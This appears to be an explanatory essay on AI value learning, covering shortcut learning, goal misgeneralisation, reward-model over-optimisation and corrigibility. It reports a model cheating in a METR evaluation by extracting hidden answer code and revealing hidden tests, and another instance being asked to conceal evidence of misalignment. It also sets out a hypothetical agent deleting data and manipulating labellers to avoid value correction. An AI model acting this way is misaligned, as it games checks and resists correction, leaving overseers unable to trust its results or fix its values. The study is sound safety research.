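Hibbard eventually withdrew his plan because he concluded that the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. That is the mistake he admits in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012), although Soares writes in a footnote that Hibbard has acknowledged the flaw about the dolls. Hibbard still considered the smiley-face argument wrong, and now also moot. His own objection is harder to answer with a better recogniser, because the modified people might really be happy. But it involves the same kind of gap, since the training examples would include no one whose wishes a machine had altered.

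Hibbard's replacement, described in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), has two stages. The first system only builds a model of the world, including each person's values, using observations from simpler AI systems that talk to people. The second system acts, and it rates each possible future by having every modelled person explore it and score it from 0 to 1. The models represent people as they were at the start, so the system gains nothing by changing what people will want later.

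In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, Hibbard calls the critics too pessimistic about machines learning human values. He compares the task with machine translation, where programs that learned from large samples of text did better than rules written by linguists. The comparison is fair for ordinary situations, but a translation program mostly handles sentences like those it learned from. The modelled person's score for an unprecedented future would itself be a guess.

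### The tank detector

Textbooks and AI safety papers often illustrate the problem with a story about the US Army. In Yudkowsky's version, researchers took 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a neural network on half the photographs, and it classified the other half perfectly. When the Pentagon tested it on different photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

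The researchers in the story did hold back a test set, but its 100 photographs came from the same days as the 100 training photographs. A test set drawn from the same collection as the training data can't reveal a coincidence that runs through the whole collection. Likewise, if the clinic set aside 1,000 of its 10,000 records, all five one-feature rules would get all 1,000 right.

The story is probably untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an investigation of its origins, collects many versions and finds no original source. The versions differ on the decade, the number of photographs, and whether the network was trained to detect tanks or to tell one army's tanks from another's. Even writers who cite the same 1992 work by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus tell it differently. The Dreyfus brothers put the tanks in sunshine, while Soares puts them under cloud. *Alignment for Advanced Machine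 Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) puts Soviet tanks in sunshine and American tanks under cloud.

The story probably began in the early 1960s, when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin heard a talk about a network that could detect tanks and asked whether it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. As far as anyone knows, nobody confirmed this. A reader of *Detecting Tanks*, a sceptical blog post about the story, found a 1964 paper by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall that may describe the research Fredkin heard about. The paper reports no such failure, and an earlier report from the project describes a processing step that removes overall brightness. The army classified the project's final reports, which may be why nobody corrected the rumour.

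*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* also argues that the story exaggerates the danger. Engineers now routinely vary the brightness and colour of training pictures, and they usually start from networks already trained on a wide range of photographs. It cites a 2011 comparison in which a car recogniser trained on ImageNet scored 57% on ImageNet's cars and 36% on cars from another collection. Despite the large drop, the recogniser had still learned something about cars. In a 2019 study, an older kind of classifier recognised horses partly by a copyright watermark, whereas a neural network relied on the horse itself.

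Coincidences like the one in the story do happen, though. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told Taylor and colleagues about a classifier in his laboratory that identified insects on microscope slides with surprising accuracy. His team had prepared the slides for different insects on different days, and the classifier was using the size of the air bubbles in the slides to tell the insects apart.

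### Shortcuts in working systems

This kind of failure is usually called shortcut learning, after *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) by Robert Geirhos and colleagues. A shortcut is a rule that does well on the standard test but fails under more demanding conditions. John Zech and colleagues (2018) documented an example in networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. About 34% of the X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from another. A network could therefore do well by identifying which hospital an X-ray came from, which networks could do almost perfectly.

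Zech's team measured how often a network gives a higher score to an X-ray with pneumonia than to one without, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone scored 0.861. A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two, but only 0.815 at a third hospital. The held-out score was misleadingly high because those X-rays had the same difference in pneumonia rates between hospitals as the training data.

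Which rule a network learns can also depend on chance. For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of one image classifier on ImageNet, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies had almost identical accuracy on the ordinary test set, but their accuracy varied much more on pictures with altered contrast or coarser pixels. The team found similar differences in medical systems, for example when a program for detecting eye disease received images from a type of camera absent from its training data. A developer who trained one copy could not tell from its ordinary test score how well it would handle such changes.

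Reward models also learn shortcuts. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists length, an agreeable tone and flattery among the features they pick up because preferred answers often have them. If an annotator prefers a longer answer because it is more complete, the label is correct, but it fits the rule "longer is better" just as well.

### The agent that ran past the coin

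A classifier that learns a shortcut makes wrong predictions, but an agent can learn the wrong goal and still be very good at pursuing it. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles and avoids monsters to reach a coin. The agent got a reward only for reaching the coin, so the reward was always correct, but the coin was at the far right of every training level.

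The team then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the monsters and crossed the gaps, but it often ran past the coin to the right-hand end of the level. Getting the coin and getting to the end had earned the same rewards in training. Placing the coin at random in as few as 2% of the training levels made the mistake considerably rarer, which is encouraging if the designers know what to vary.

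In another of their tests, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually chose the gem, so it had apparently learned the colour and not the shape. Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version of this test for *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They found that an agent's preference could change when they repeated the same training with different random numbers. D'Amour's team had seen the same effect in classifiers, but here the random numbers affected what the agent pursued.

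Ordinary training maximises the average reward over all levels. If the coin is somewhere unusual in one level out of 10,000, an agent that always runs to the end loses only 0.01% of the possible reward, so training does little to correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes using regret instead, which is the difference between the reward the agent gets in a level and the reward it could have got there. A training program that searches for the levels with the most regret will keep returning to the unusual one until the agent gets the coin.

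The paper proves that, under its assumptions, an agent that nearly maximises average reward may still pursue the wrong goal, while one that nearly minimises its worst regret can't. In simple grid worlds, training methods that search for levels with high regret did better than ordinary training, although they didn't always find the ideal behaviour. But the search works only if the program can generate the unusual level and the reward is correct there. For the clinic, someone would have to produce and label a case in which the tumour is gone but the patient never agreed.

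### Which questions should an agent ask?

The agent could look for the missing cases itself and ask its operators about them. Soares calls for an agent that can find dimensions that might matter but on which the data give little information. This task is called ambiguity identification. In the smile example, the agent would notice that every happy figure in its data has a brain, and ask whether the brain matters before building any dolls.

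However, the figures in the data have many other things in common. Soares imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation. By the time it asks whether brains are necessary, the programmers have long since lost interest. People find it obvious that brains matter more than wind, but the system has no reason to ask about one before the other if neither varies in the data.

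He suggests studying how people learn concepts from a few examples, and cites work by the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues. A child who sees three horses and hears "horse" each time doesn't conclude that the word means "animal". If it did, three randomly chosen examples would be unlikely to all be horses; if one animal in 100 were a horse, the chance would be one in a million. The child also doesn't conclude that the word means "horse, but not a Clydesdale", because that is an odd thing to have a word for.

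The first half of this reasoning is easy to program, but it assumes that the examples are a random sample of everything the label covers. The clinic's good treatments all took place in the new building because the clinic had no others. A learner that treated them as a random sample would conclude that the building mattered. The second half requires a sense of which categories are natural, which the system in Soares's example lacks.

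Sometimes the operators don't know the answer either. Yudkowsky gives the example of Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman on life support. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off her life support would be murder, because nobody in ancient Greece was in her condition. To judge her case, the people who labelled the pictures would have had to consider questions that had never come up. Asking them is still better than guessing, but their answer may be a new decision rather than a report of what they already valued.

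### Knowing what it knows

Taylor and colleagues made the task more precise by posing it as a machine learning problem, in which a system must detect cases that its training data don't settle and ask about them only when necessary. They discussed several existing methods.

A Bayesian classifier keeps a probability for each setting of its internal variables. If one variable represents how much brightness matters, and the data fit several values of it, the classifier will be uncertain about a picture where brightness would decide the answer. This works if the classifier has the right variables, which is hard to ensure. Ordinary neural networks don't keep such probabilities and tend to be overconfident.

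Another method, conformal prediction, gives a set of possible answers instead of one. Under certain assumptions about the order of the cases, the set contains the right answer at a given rate, for example about 95% of the time. An ambiguous case usually gets a set with more than one answer, which could prompt the agent to ask a question. But at that rate, the sets would leave out the right answer about 50 times in 1,000 decisions, and Taylor and colleagues are concerned with agents for which a single error could be serious.

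They give more attention to "knows what it knows" learning, or KWIK, which Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh introduced in 2008. The learner keeps every candidate rule that fits the labels so far. If they all agree about a new case, it answers. If they disagree, it says it doesn't know, and a person supplies the label. In the simplest version, each such label eliminates at least one candidate, so a learner with five candidates asks at most four questions. After that it makes no mistakes, if one of the five is correct.

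That condition matters. Suppose the clinic's learner considers only the five one-feature rules, while the judges think a treatment is good if the tumour is gone and the patient agreed.

| New case | Rules that rate it good | Rules that rate it bad | What happens | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tumour gone, happy, at home; didn't agree; old building | tumour, happiness, home | agreement, building | The learner asks, and the judge labels it bad. | agreement, building |
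| tumour gone, happy, at home; agreed; old building | agreement | building | The learner asks, and the judge labels it good. | agreement |
| tumour still there; agreed; old building | agreement | none | The learner doesn't ask, and rates it good. | agreement |

After two sensible questions and two correct answers, the learner is certain of the wrong rule. It never asks about the third patient because no remaining rule gives a different answer. Including every possible rule would prevent this mistake, but the learner would then have to ask about all 30 combinations, because however many answers it had, half of the remaining rules would rate any unseen combination as good and half as bad. The list of candidate rules has to be short enough to allow some generalisation and still include the right rule. Choosing such a list requires already knowing quite a lot about human values.

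According to Taylor and colleagues, efficient KWIK methods existed in 2016 only for simple kinds of rules, such as small finite sets. One extension allows for cases where no candidate rule is correct, but the number of questions it needs can grow exponentially with the number of features, even for weighted sums of features.

### Conservative concepts

A system that can't ask about everything could at least avoid unusual cases. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a machine that has to make screwdrivers after seeing 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may also cover extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheaper to make. The strictest rule covers only the 10,000 screwdrivers in the data, so the machine could never make a new one. A conservative concept would lie between these extremes, so that the machine makes a fairly average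 screwdriver.

Nobody knew exactly how to define such a concept. One suggestion was to train a second system to tell new screwdrivers from the originals, and reward the first when the second can't tell them apart. But the second system may detect a difference in the paint that the first can't correct because it lacks the right shade. Another builds on ambiguity identification, and counts something as a screwdriver only if it is unambiguously one.

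In the clinic, only a treatment with all five features would be unambiguously good. An agent with this concept would not treat anyone without consent, but it would also refuse to cure a willing patient in the old building. The refusal does little harm if a nurse can overrule it. Caution does more harm when the agent is meant to find something new, since a better cancer drug is by definition unlike the drugs in the file. Caution also protects only against differences that the record contains, so if no field records consent, a treatment given without it looks ordinary to the agent.

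### Training rules to disagree

A KWIK learner starts from a list of candidate rules, while a neural network normally ends up with just one. Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn found a way to get several from the same data in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022). Their method needs some unlabelled examples in which the features no longer go together. With two rules f₁ and f₂, training minimises roughly

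(errors of f₁ and f₂ on the labelled examples) + λ · I(f₁; f₂)

where I is the mutual information between their answers on the unlabelled examples, which is zero if one answer reveals nothing about the other. The number λ determines how much this counts. Both rules therefore have to fit the labels, but they also have to differ elsewhere. If every cow in the labelled pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand, one rule may learn the animal and the other the ground. A person then labels a few pictures on which they disagree, and the system keeps the rule that gets them right.

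In 2022, Stuart Armstrong and colleagues at Aligned AI designed a test for such methods that recalls the dispute about Hibbard. In the labelled pictures of their HappyFaces dataset, every smiling face has "HAPPY" written across it, and every unsmiling face has "SAD". The unlabelled pictures include smiling faces with "SAD" and unsmiling faces with "HAPPY". The labels don't distinguish the expression from the word, and a system passes if it produces a separate classifier for each.

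*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea by requiring the rules to disagree confidently on only some of the unlabelled examples, since two sensible rules may well agree about most cases. This method did as well as or better than earlier ones on tests where the misleading feature accompanies the right one in every labelled example.

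These methods solve part of the problem, because they find the question to ask as well as the rules. A few pictures of a doll among the unlabelled data might be enough for a system to discover that "looks happy" and "is a happy person" are different, but someone still has to supply those pictures. In the clinic, a system could learn to separate agreement from the building if new records included willing patients in the old building, but not from the original 10,000 records alone. Disagreement between rules also doesn't show that the difference matters, so a system with enough varied data might still begin by asking about the wind.

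### Lava and simulated behaviour

An agent could also treat its goal as incomplete from the start. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, develops this idea with the example of a designer who writes rewards for a robot that has to reach a target across grass and dirt. The designer tests the rewards only on maps with these two kinds of ground. Later, the robot meets lava, which the designer never considered. An ordinary robot would apply the written rewards and might walk straight across the lava.

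Their robot takes the written rewards as evidence of what the designer wanted in the environment where the designer tested them. It assumes that

P(written rewards | true rewards) ∝ exp(β · V)

where V is how good, by the true rewards, the resulting behaviour would be in the test environment, and β measures how carefully the designer chose. Since the test maps contained no lava, V is the same whether lava is terrible, harmless or wonderful. The robot therefore remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the beginning.

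A robot that is uncertain about the value of lava may still walk into it. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step, the path across the lava takes 4 steps and the way round takes 10. If the robot thinks that lava is equally likely to be worth −20, 0 or 20, the average is 0, so crossing is worth −4 and going round −10. A robot that maximises the average therefore crosses the lava. A robot that compares worst cases goes round, because crossing could be worth −24 and going round is still worth −10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this kind of risk-averse planning, and their robots avoided the lava. A robot that plans this way would also avoid a harmless new kind of ground, so the method has the same drawback as conservative concepts.

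A robot can show people what it might do, instead of either crossing the lava or avoiding everything new. ReQueST, which Siddharth Reddy and colleagues described in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), first learns a model of its environment from examples of behaviour. It uses this model to generate imaginary sequences and asks a person to rate them, so it can learn that an outcome is disastrous before causing it. The system trains several reward models on the ratings, then looks for further sequences that it expects to be very good or very bad, sequences on which the reward models' predictions differ, and sequences unlike any it has shown before.

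Reddy's team tested the method with simulated users on three small tasks, including a car-racing game. Matthew Rahtz and colleagues then tried it with human contractors in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), where an agent collected objects in a simulated 3D world. The agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by standard reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that people can label events that have not happened, as long as the model can generate them and the judge can see what is wrong. Falling off an edge meets both conditions, but a judge might not be able to tell from a video whether a patient had agreed to her treatment.

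### Can values explain one another?

All these methods treat the features of an outcome as separate items that the agent has to ask about one by one. De Font-Reaulx thinks this makes the task look harder than it is. He calls the task of predicting how people would value outcomes they have never reacted to the value generalization problem. To infer such values from more basic ones, he writes the value of an outcome o as

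V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is the value o has in itself, and Impact(o, xᵢ) is the difference that o makes to the expected value of some further outcome xᵢ. For the person with the flu shot, r is zero and the whole value comes from the lower risk of flu.

This works well for many catastrophes. An agent that had learned even a rough list of basic values would rate a plan to poison a city's water as terrible, even if none of its labels mentioned poisoned water. However, De Font-Reaulx argues for this without testing it in an experiment.

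Imitations of what the judges value are a harder test. Suppose half the people in a set of photographs are happy, and that 80% of happy people smile but only 10% of unhappy people do. The judges care only about happiness, which they value at 100. The probability that a smiling person is happy is 0.40/0.45, or 89%, and the probability that an unsmiling person is happy is 0.10/0.55, or 18%. The judges will therefore rate smiling people about 71 points higher. These ratings fit two explanations. An agent could correctly conclude that happiness is worth 100 and smiles are worth nothing in themselves, or wrongly conclude that a smile is worth 71 in itself and happiness is worth nothing.

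De Font-Reaulx wants Impact to measure what would happen if someone deliberately brought about o, so his formula should not count a smile as a cause of happiness. Painting a smile on a doll makes nobody happy. The agent correctly gives the doll zero under the first explanation, but gives it 71 under the second, because r(smile) is 71. The structure passes on this mistake because the labels do not determine which values are basic.

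The structure could still improve the agent's questions. Removing people's brains would affect almost everything they care about, while a change in the breeze would affect very little. An agent that asked first about the features with the largest impact would ask about brains before wind, which is the order Soares wanted. But it would calculate that impact from the basic values it had already learned. If it had learned to value smiles for their own sake, and knew that a doll can smile without a brain, it would have no reason to ask about brains first.

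## Why does acting on a learned ranking expose its errors?

The ranking an agent learns will contain some mistakes, whatever questions the agent asks. In image recognition, a rare mistake affects only the picture it occurs on. But an agent searches for the outcome it ranks highest, so a rare mistake can determine what it does.

Suppose the clinic's agent considers a million treatment plans, only one of which is excellent. Its classifier rates that plan as excellent, but it also gives that rating to 1 in 10,000 of the others, or about 100 plans. If the agent picks at random from the plans rated excellent, it picks a misclassified one about 99% of the time, even though the classifier is right about 99.99% of all plans. For the same reason, most positive results can be wrong when doctors screen for a rare disease.

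The example assumes that the false plans get the same rating as the true one. If the true plan had the highest rating, the agent would choose it, and if even one false plan were rated higher than the true one, the agent would always be wrong. It also assumes that the classifier errs as rarely on the agent's plans as it did in testing, which is optimistic if many of the plans are unlike anything in the test set.

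Search does little harm when good plans are common. If one plan in ten were excellent, the agent would be choosing among 100,000 excellent plans and about 90 wrongly rated as excellent. A short search is also fairly safe. An agent that looks at only 100 plans has about a 1% chance of finding one that its classifier labels excellent, and otherwise it can fall back on an ordinary treatment. People could also check all 101 candidates by hand, if they can see what is wrong with the false ones. If no rating is off by more than 1 point, the top-rated plan is at most 2 points worse than the best plan. But this requires a limit on the largest error, and a test score measures only the average error.

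### Extreme solutions

Soares argues that the best solution to a goal tends to lie at an extreme. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who remarked in 2014 that if a goal depends on only some of the variables, a system that optimises it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". People may care about one of those variables.

For example, the clinic's agent may have 100 staff hours to divide between treating patients and explaining treatments to them. Each hour of treatment cures two people. If the agent's rating counts only cures, its highest-rated plan spends all 100 hours on treatment and none on explanations.

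Soares compares this with linear programming, a method for maximising a linear function under linear constraints. The possible solutions form a shape with flat sides, and if the shape has corners and a maximum exists, at least one corner reaches it. The comparison is loose because the theorem requires everything to be linear. For example, a drug that does nothing at low doses and poisons people at high ones has its best dose somewhere in between. Neglected variables also don't always go to extremes. If the clinic's wall colour affects neither cures nor costs, the agent has no reason to choose a strange one. Explanations, by contrast, fall to zero because they take hours away from treatment. Most things people value take time or money, so this kind of competition is common.

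Acting on a learned ranking is also dangerous because most labels come from ordinary cases. If every labelled patient got between 10 and 25 milligrams of a drug, and those who got more did better, the rule "more is better" fits all the labels. An agent that follows this rule will choose the largest dose it can give, which is above any dose in the labelled data.

### Small errors and large regret

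For an agent, the important quantity is its regret, here measured against what it could have achieved with the correct ranking. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, worked out how regret depends on a ranking's errors when developers train a language model against it. They assume that training turns the original model π into

π_r(x) ∝ π(x) · exp(β · r(x))

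where x is an output, r(x) is its learned rating, and β is how hard the training pushes for high ratings. Let h be the true rating, and suppose people label outputs from a distribution ρ that includes everything the original model can produce. Then

regret ≤ (β/2) · C · Var_ρ(h − r)

The last term measures the errors on the labelled outputs. The coverage factor C is the largest ratio between how often a trained model produces some output and how often that output turns up for labelling. (It covers models trained on r, on h or on any mixture of the two, and regret includes a penalty for moving away from the original model.)

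A simplified version of their example illustrates the bound. A model writes a bad medical note once in 1,000 tries. Good notes are worth 0 and bad ones −1, but the judge mistakenly gives bad ones +1. On the model's ordinary notes, the judge's average squared error is only 0.004. With β = 1, training raises the share of bad notes to about 0.3%, and the bound is about 0.005. With β = 10 and the same judge errors, about 96% of the notes are bad, and the bound is about 19, which is too high to guarantee anything useful. So regret can be low or high even when the average error on ordinary outputs is low.

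The bound also suggests a remedy, which is to label the outputs that training would make common. Dandapanthula and colleagues start from the outputs the model would produce after training against the uncorrected judge, and give the rarer ones extra weight. This minimises their bound on regret if the true ratings are close enough to the judge's, but they admit that designers usually can't verify this condition.

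They tested it on a language model that writes clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. An automated judge rewarded complete notes, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure nobody had mentioned. The team corrected the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes, then used the corrected judge to train the model.

| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality |
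|---|---|---|
| before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| trained after labels on ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| trained after labels chosen by the new method | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Another language model judged quality in place of physicians, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. In a second experiment, on trivia questions, the judge rated answers higher when they agreed with the user. The original model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and optimising for the judge's ratings raised this to 37.7%. After 256 labels on ordinary answers, the error rate was still above 33%, because nearly all of those answers were correct. With 256 labels chosen by the new method, the error rate was 2.1%.

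### Robots that fooled their classifiers

Roboticists met the same problem when they tried to replace hand-written rewards with examples. They trained a classifier on pictures of a finished task and used its rating as the robot's reward. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) compared this approach with one that keeps retraining the classifier. The fixed classifier learned to tell successful states from states that a robot reaches by moving at random. Once the robot begins to learn, it reaches other states, and the classifier may mistake some of those for success.

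Their method keeps retraining the classifier as the robot acts, using every state the robot reaches as an example of failure. This includes states that the classifier had wrongly labelled as successes. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to crawl to a spot 3 metres away. It ended up 2.71 metres from the spot on average with the fixed classifier, and 0.64 metres with the retrained one. The method also labels the robot's real successes as failures, so the classifier depends on the user's examples of success and may need thousands of them.

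Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, reduced that number by having the robot ask. At regular intervals, the system showed a person the state that the classifier rated highest since the last question, and the person said whether it was a success. With 80 example pictures and 25 to 75 questions per task, a real robot arm learned three tasks in one to four hours each. The success rates come from ten trials:

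| Task | Fixed classifier | Questions only | Fresh negatives only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| put a book on a shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

Methods for finding ambiguities usually request labels for cases where the learner is uncertain. Singh and colleagues tried this and got poor results. The robot seeks out states that the classifier rates highly, so the errors that matter are failures rated as successes, and the classifier may be confident about those. Requesting labels for the highest-rated states finds these errors sooner.

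### Over-optimised reward models

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in language models in a 2023 study. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes their method. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. When they optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, the smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score could eventually fall. Larger reward models and more labels reduced the problem but did not remove it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still advises developers to check a finished system against fresh human judgements.

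*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a change in the range of cases. The reward model learns from the original model's responses, but then has to rate responses that become less and less like them as training continues. Retraining the reward model during this process, giving more weight to labelled responses that the current model would be likely to give, improved results in summarising and chat. This reweighting needs no new labels, but it can't help with kinds of response that have no labels.

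Best-of-N selection, the simplest form of optimisation, involves no further training. A language model writes N responses, and the system returns the one that the reward model rates highest. A larger N raises the chance of a good response, but the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that it also raises the chance of one that exploits the reward model's errors. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a common pattern in which quality first rises with N and then falls.

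Quality need not fall, however. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the average true value of the chosen response as

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N · uᴺ⁻¹ du

where u is a response's rank, from 0 for the lowest-rated to 1 for the highest, and Q(u) is the average true value of responses at that rank. As N grows, the weight moves to the top ranks. With N = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% nearly half the time. V can fall only if Q turns downwards somewhere, which depends on what kinds of errors the ratings contain:

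| Errors in the ratings | True value of the winner as N grows |
|---|---|
| bell-shaped, so that huge errors are extremely rare | keeps rising towards the best possible |
| Laplace, with large errors somewhat more common | rises, then levels off |
| heavy-tailed, with occasional huge errors | eventually returns to that of a random choice |
| bell-shaped, but larger for bad responses | can fall below that of a random choice |

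The first three rows assume that errors don't depend on how good a response is. An extremely high rating is probably due to real quality if huge errors are extremely rare. When they are less rare, the rating is more likely due to a huge error, so it is almost no evidence of quality.

Gui and colleagues then tested 13 reward models on five tasks with answers that a computer can check, using 32 responses per question. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-rated eighth of the responses was worse than the average response, and all six involved writing code. One reward model's choices were most often correct when it picked from two responses, and were correct 5.9 percentage points less often when it picked from 32. For three others, choosing among more responses only made the results worse. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted the failures about as well as a statistic for the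 top ranks did, so high ranking accuracy is some protection in practice. But we can't tell from a test with 32 responses what an agent would find among a million plans.

### When cheating counts as success

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The estimate depends almost entirely on what counts as success.

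METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it made intermediate submissions containing code that revealed the hidden tests.

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
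|---|---|---|
| as failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| as success | more than 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement and thinks that the prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. Still, a "passed" result from an automatic test is a success label, and here attempts passed without achieving the intended result often enough to change the estimate more than twentyfold. If a developer trained on such labels without detecting the cheating, the model would learn from the cheating attempts as if they were successes.

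### An agent that expects correction

An agent can also affect the labels it will get later. Suppose the clinic's agent has learned that a treatment is good if the patient has signed a form. It treats 100 patients a month. Its operators plan to add labels from interviews, which will show that many patients didn't understand what they signed. The agent predicts that after training on these labels, it will spend more time on explanations and treat only 60 patients a month.

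Soares's worry that such an agent might remove its own learning mechanism rests on three conditions:

1. It predicts that more training data would lower the ratings of outcomes it now rates highly.
2. It predicts that it would then bring about fewer of those outcomes.
3. Some available action removes the mechanism.

All three hold in the clinic if the agent can delete the interviews. The agent expects 60 treatments a month that it currently rates as good if it keeps learning, and 100 if it deletes the interviews, so it deletes them. Programmers could try to protect the relevant code, but Soares doubts that anyone could trust such protection once the agent can model and modify itself. A corrigible agent would instead rate removing the mechanism low.

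Influencing the people who give the labels may be easier than blocking the labels. In his 2015 paper on motivated value selection, Armstrong suggests that an agent could choose whom to ask, ask when people are tired, or use examples that steer them toward the answer it prefers. The clinic's agent, for example, might ask about consent only at the end of a night shift.

So far, there is little evidence that existing systems do this to preserve their values. METR mentions incidents, reported by OpenAI, in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. Concealing such evidence would distort what the developers learn, but the incidents don't show that the model expected new labels to change its values.

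### Cake or death

Armstrong analyses the problem with an example from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent thinks that baking cakes and killing people are equally likely to be the right thing to do. It can bake one cake or kill three people, and it can ask its programmers first.

| The agent | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
|---|---|---|
| judges its future actions by its present values | 1 | 1.5 |
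| judges them by the values it will have then | 2 | 1.5 |
| does the same, but already knows the answer will be "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |
| does the same, and has already adopted that answer | 1 | 1 |

If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, because it gives each option half weight, which makes three deaths worth 1.5 and one cake worth 0.5. The agent in the first row doesn't ask because, by its present values, baking one cake is worth less than causing three deaths. The second agent asks because it expects to fully value whichever it produces, one cake or three deaths, for an average of 2. The third agent avoids asking because it knows the answer will commit it to the option it can produce less of.

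The third agent's mistake is to predict what it will come to value without valuing it yet. Armstrong calls the remedy "conservation of expected ethics". For every candidate utility function u and every action a,

E[P(u is correct) after a] = P(u is correct) now

Asking may still change the agent's mind, but the agent can't predict in which direction. Ordinary beliefs are similar, since someone who is certain that tomorrow's evidence will convince her of a claim should already believe it.

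This rule isn't quite enough. Suppose the agent can make three of either cake or death and one of the other, but doesn't yet know which it can make more of. It expects to hear that the right option is the one it can make less of. Cake and death remain equally likely to be right, so the rule holds, but the agent expects a value of 1 if it hears this and 1.5 if it doesn't. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold given any fact the agent might learn. He doesn't know how to build such an agent, and suspects that this stronger rule may be too strict to be useful.

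The "indifferent" agent is his alternative. When it switches from utility function u to v, its total utility becomes

v − E(v if the switch happens) + E(u if it fails)

plus a constant from earlier switches. In the clinic, the agent expects 100 under its old values and 60 under the new ones, so it gets 40 points in compensation and expects 100 either way. Before the switch it pursues u, and afterwards v, and it gains nothing by blocking the change or hurrying it along.

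An indifferent agent also has no motive to keep the mechanism working. It might let the mechanism break, or build other agents that lack it. It would give up everything it will later value for a tiny gain by its present values. Designers could add a preference for learning, but that would upset the balance that makes the agent indifferent. The method also works just as well for switching the agent to terrible values. Armstrong says that making the agent converge on good values is the much bigger part of the problem.

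### Searching less, labelling more and staying uncertain

Designers could limit how hard the agent searches. Gui and colleagues chose a maximum N for each combination of task and reward model on one half of the data and tested it on the other. Compared with always choosing from 32 responses, this raised correctness by 0.9 percentage points overall and by 9.2 points in the six bad combinations. Setting the limit requires cases in which the true result is known. A limit also makes good plans harder to find when they are rare. An agent that looks at only 100 plans will almost certainly miss the one excellent plan in a million. And a short search may still include deleting the interviews, because that plan is simple.

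Continued labelling worked for the robots because a person could see whether the mug was on the coaster and a misplaced mug harms nobody. An advanced agent's first false success could be a disaster, so people would have to label such outcomes before the agent causes them, for example by labelling simulated behaviour, as in ReQueST. The agent must also accept the new labels.

Uncertainty about values gives an agent a reason to accept them, as the second agent in Armstrong's table shows. It can also make the agent's choices more cautious. *From Curiosity to Caution* proposes a pessimistic form of best-of-N selection that leaves the reward model unchanged. Other researchers train several reward models and compare their ratings, which reduces the exploitation of errors but doesn't eliminate it, because the comparison can't reveal a mistake that all the models share.

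## Do language models that already understand human values remove the problem?

The clinic's agent started with no information about what people value, so everything it learned came from labels. A language model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. If someone describes the clinic's case to a good model and asks whether the treatment was acceptable, its answer will include the objection that nobody asked the patient, even though it had no file of labelled treatments to learn from.

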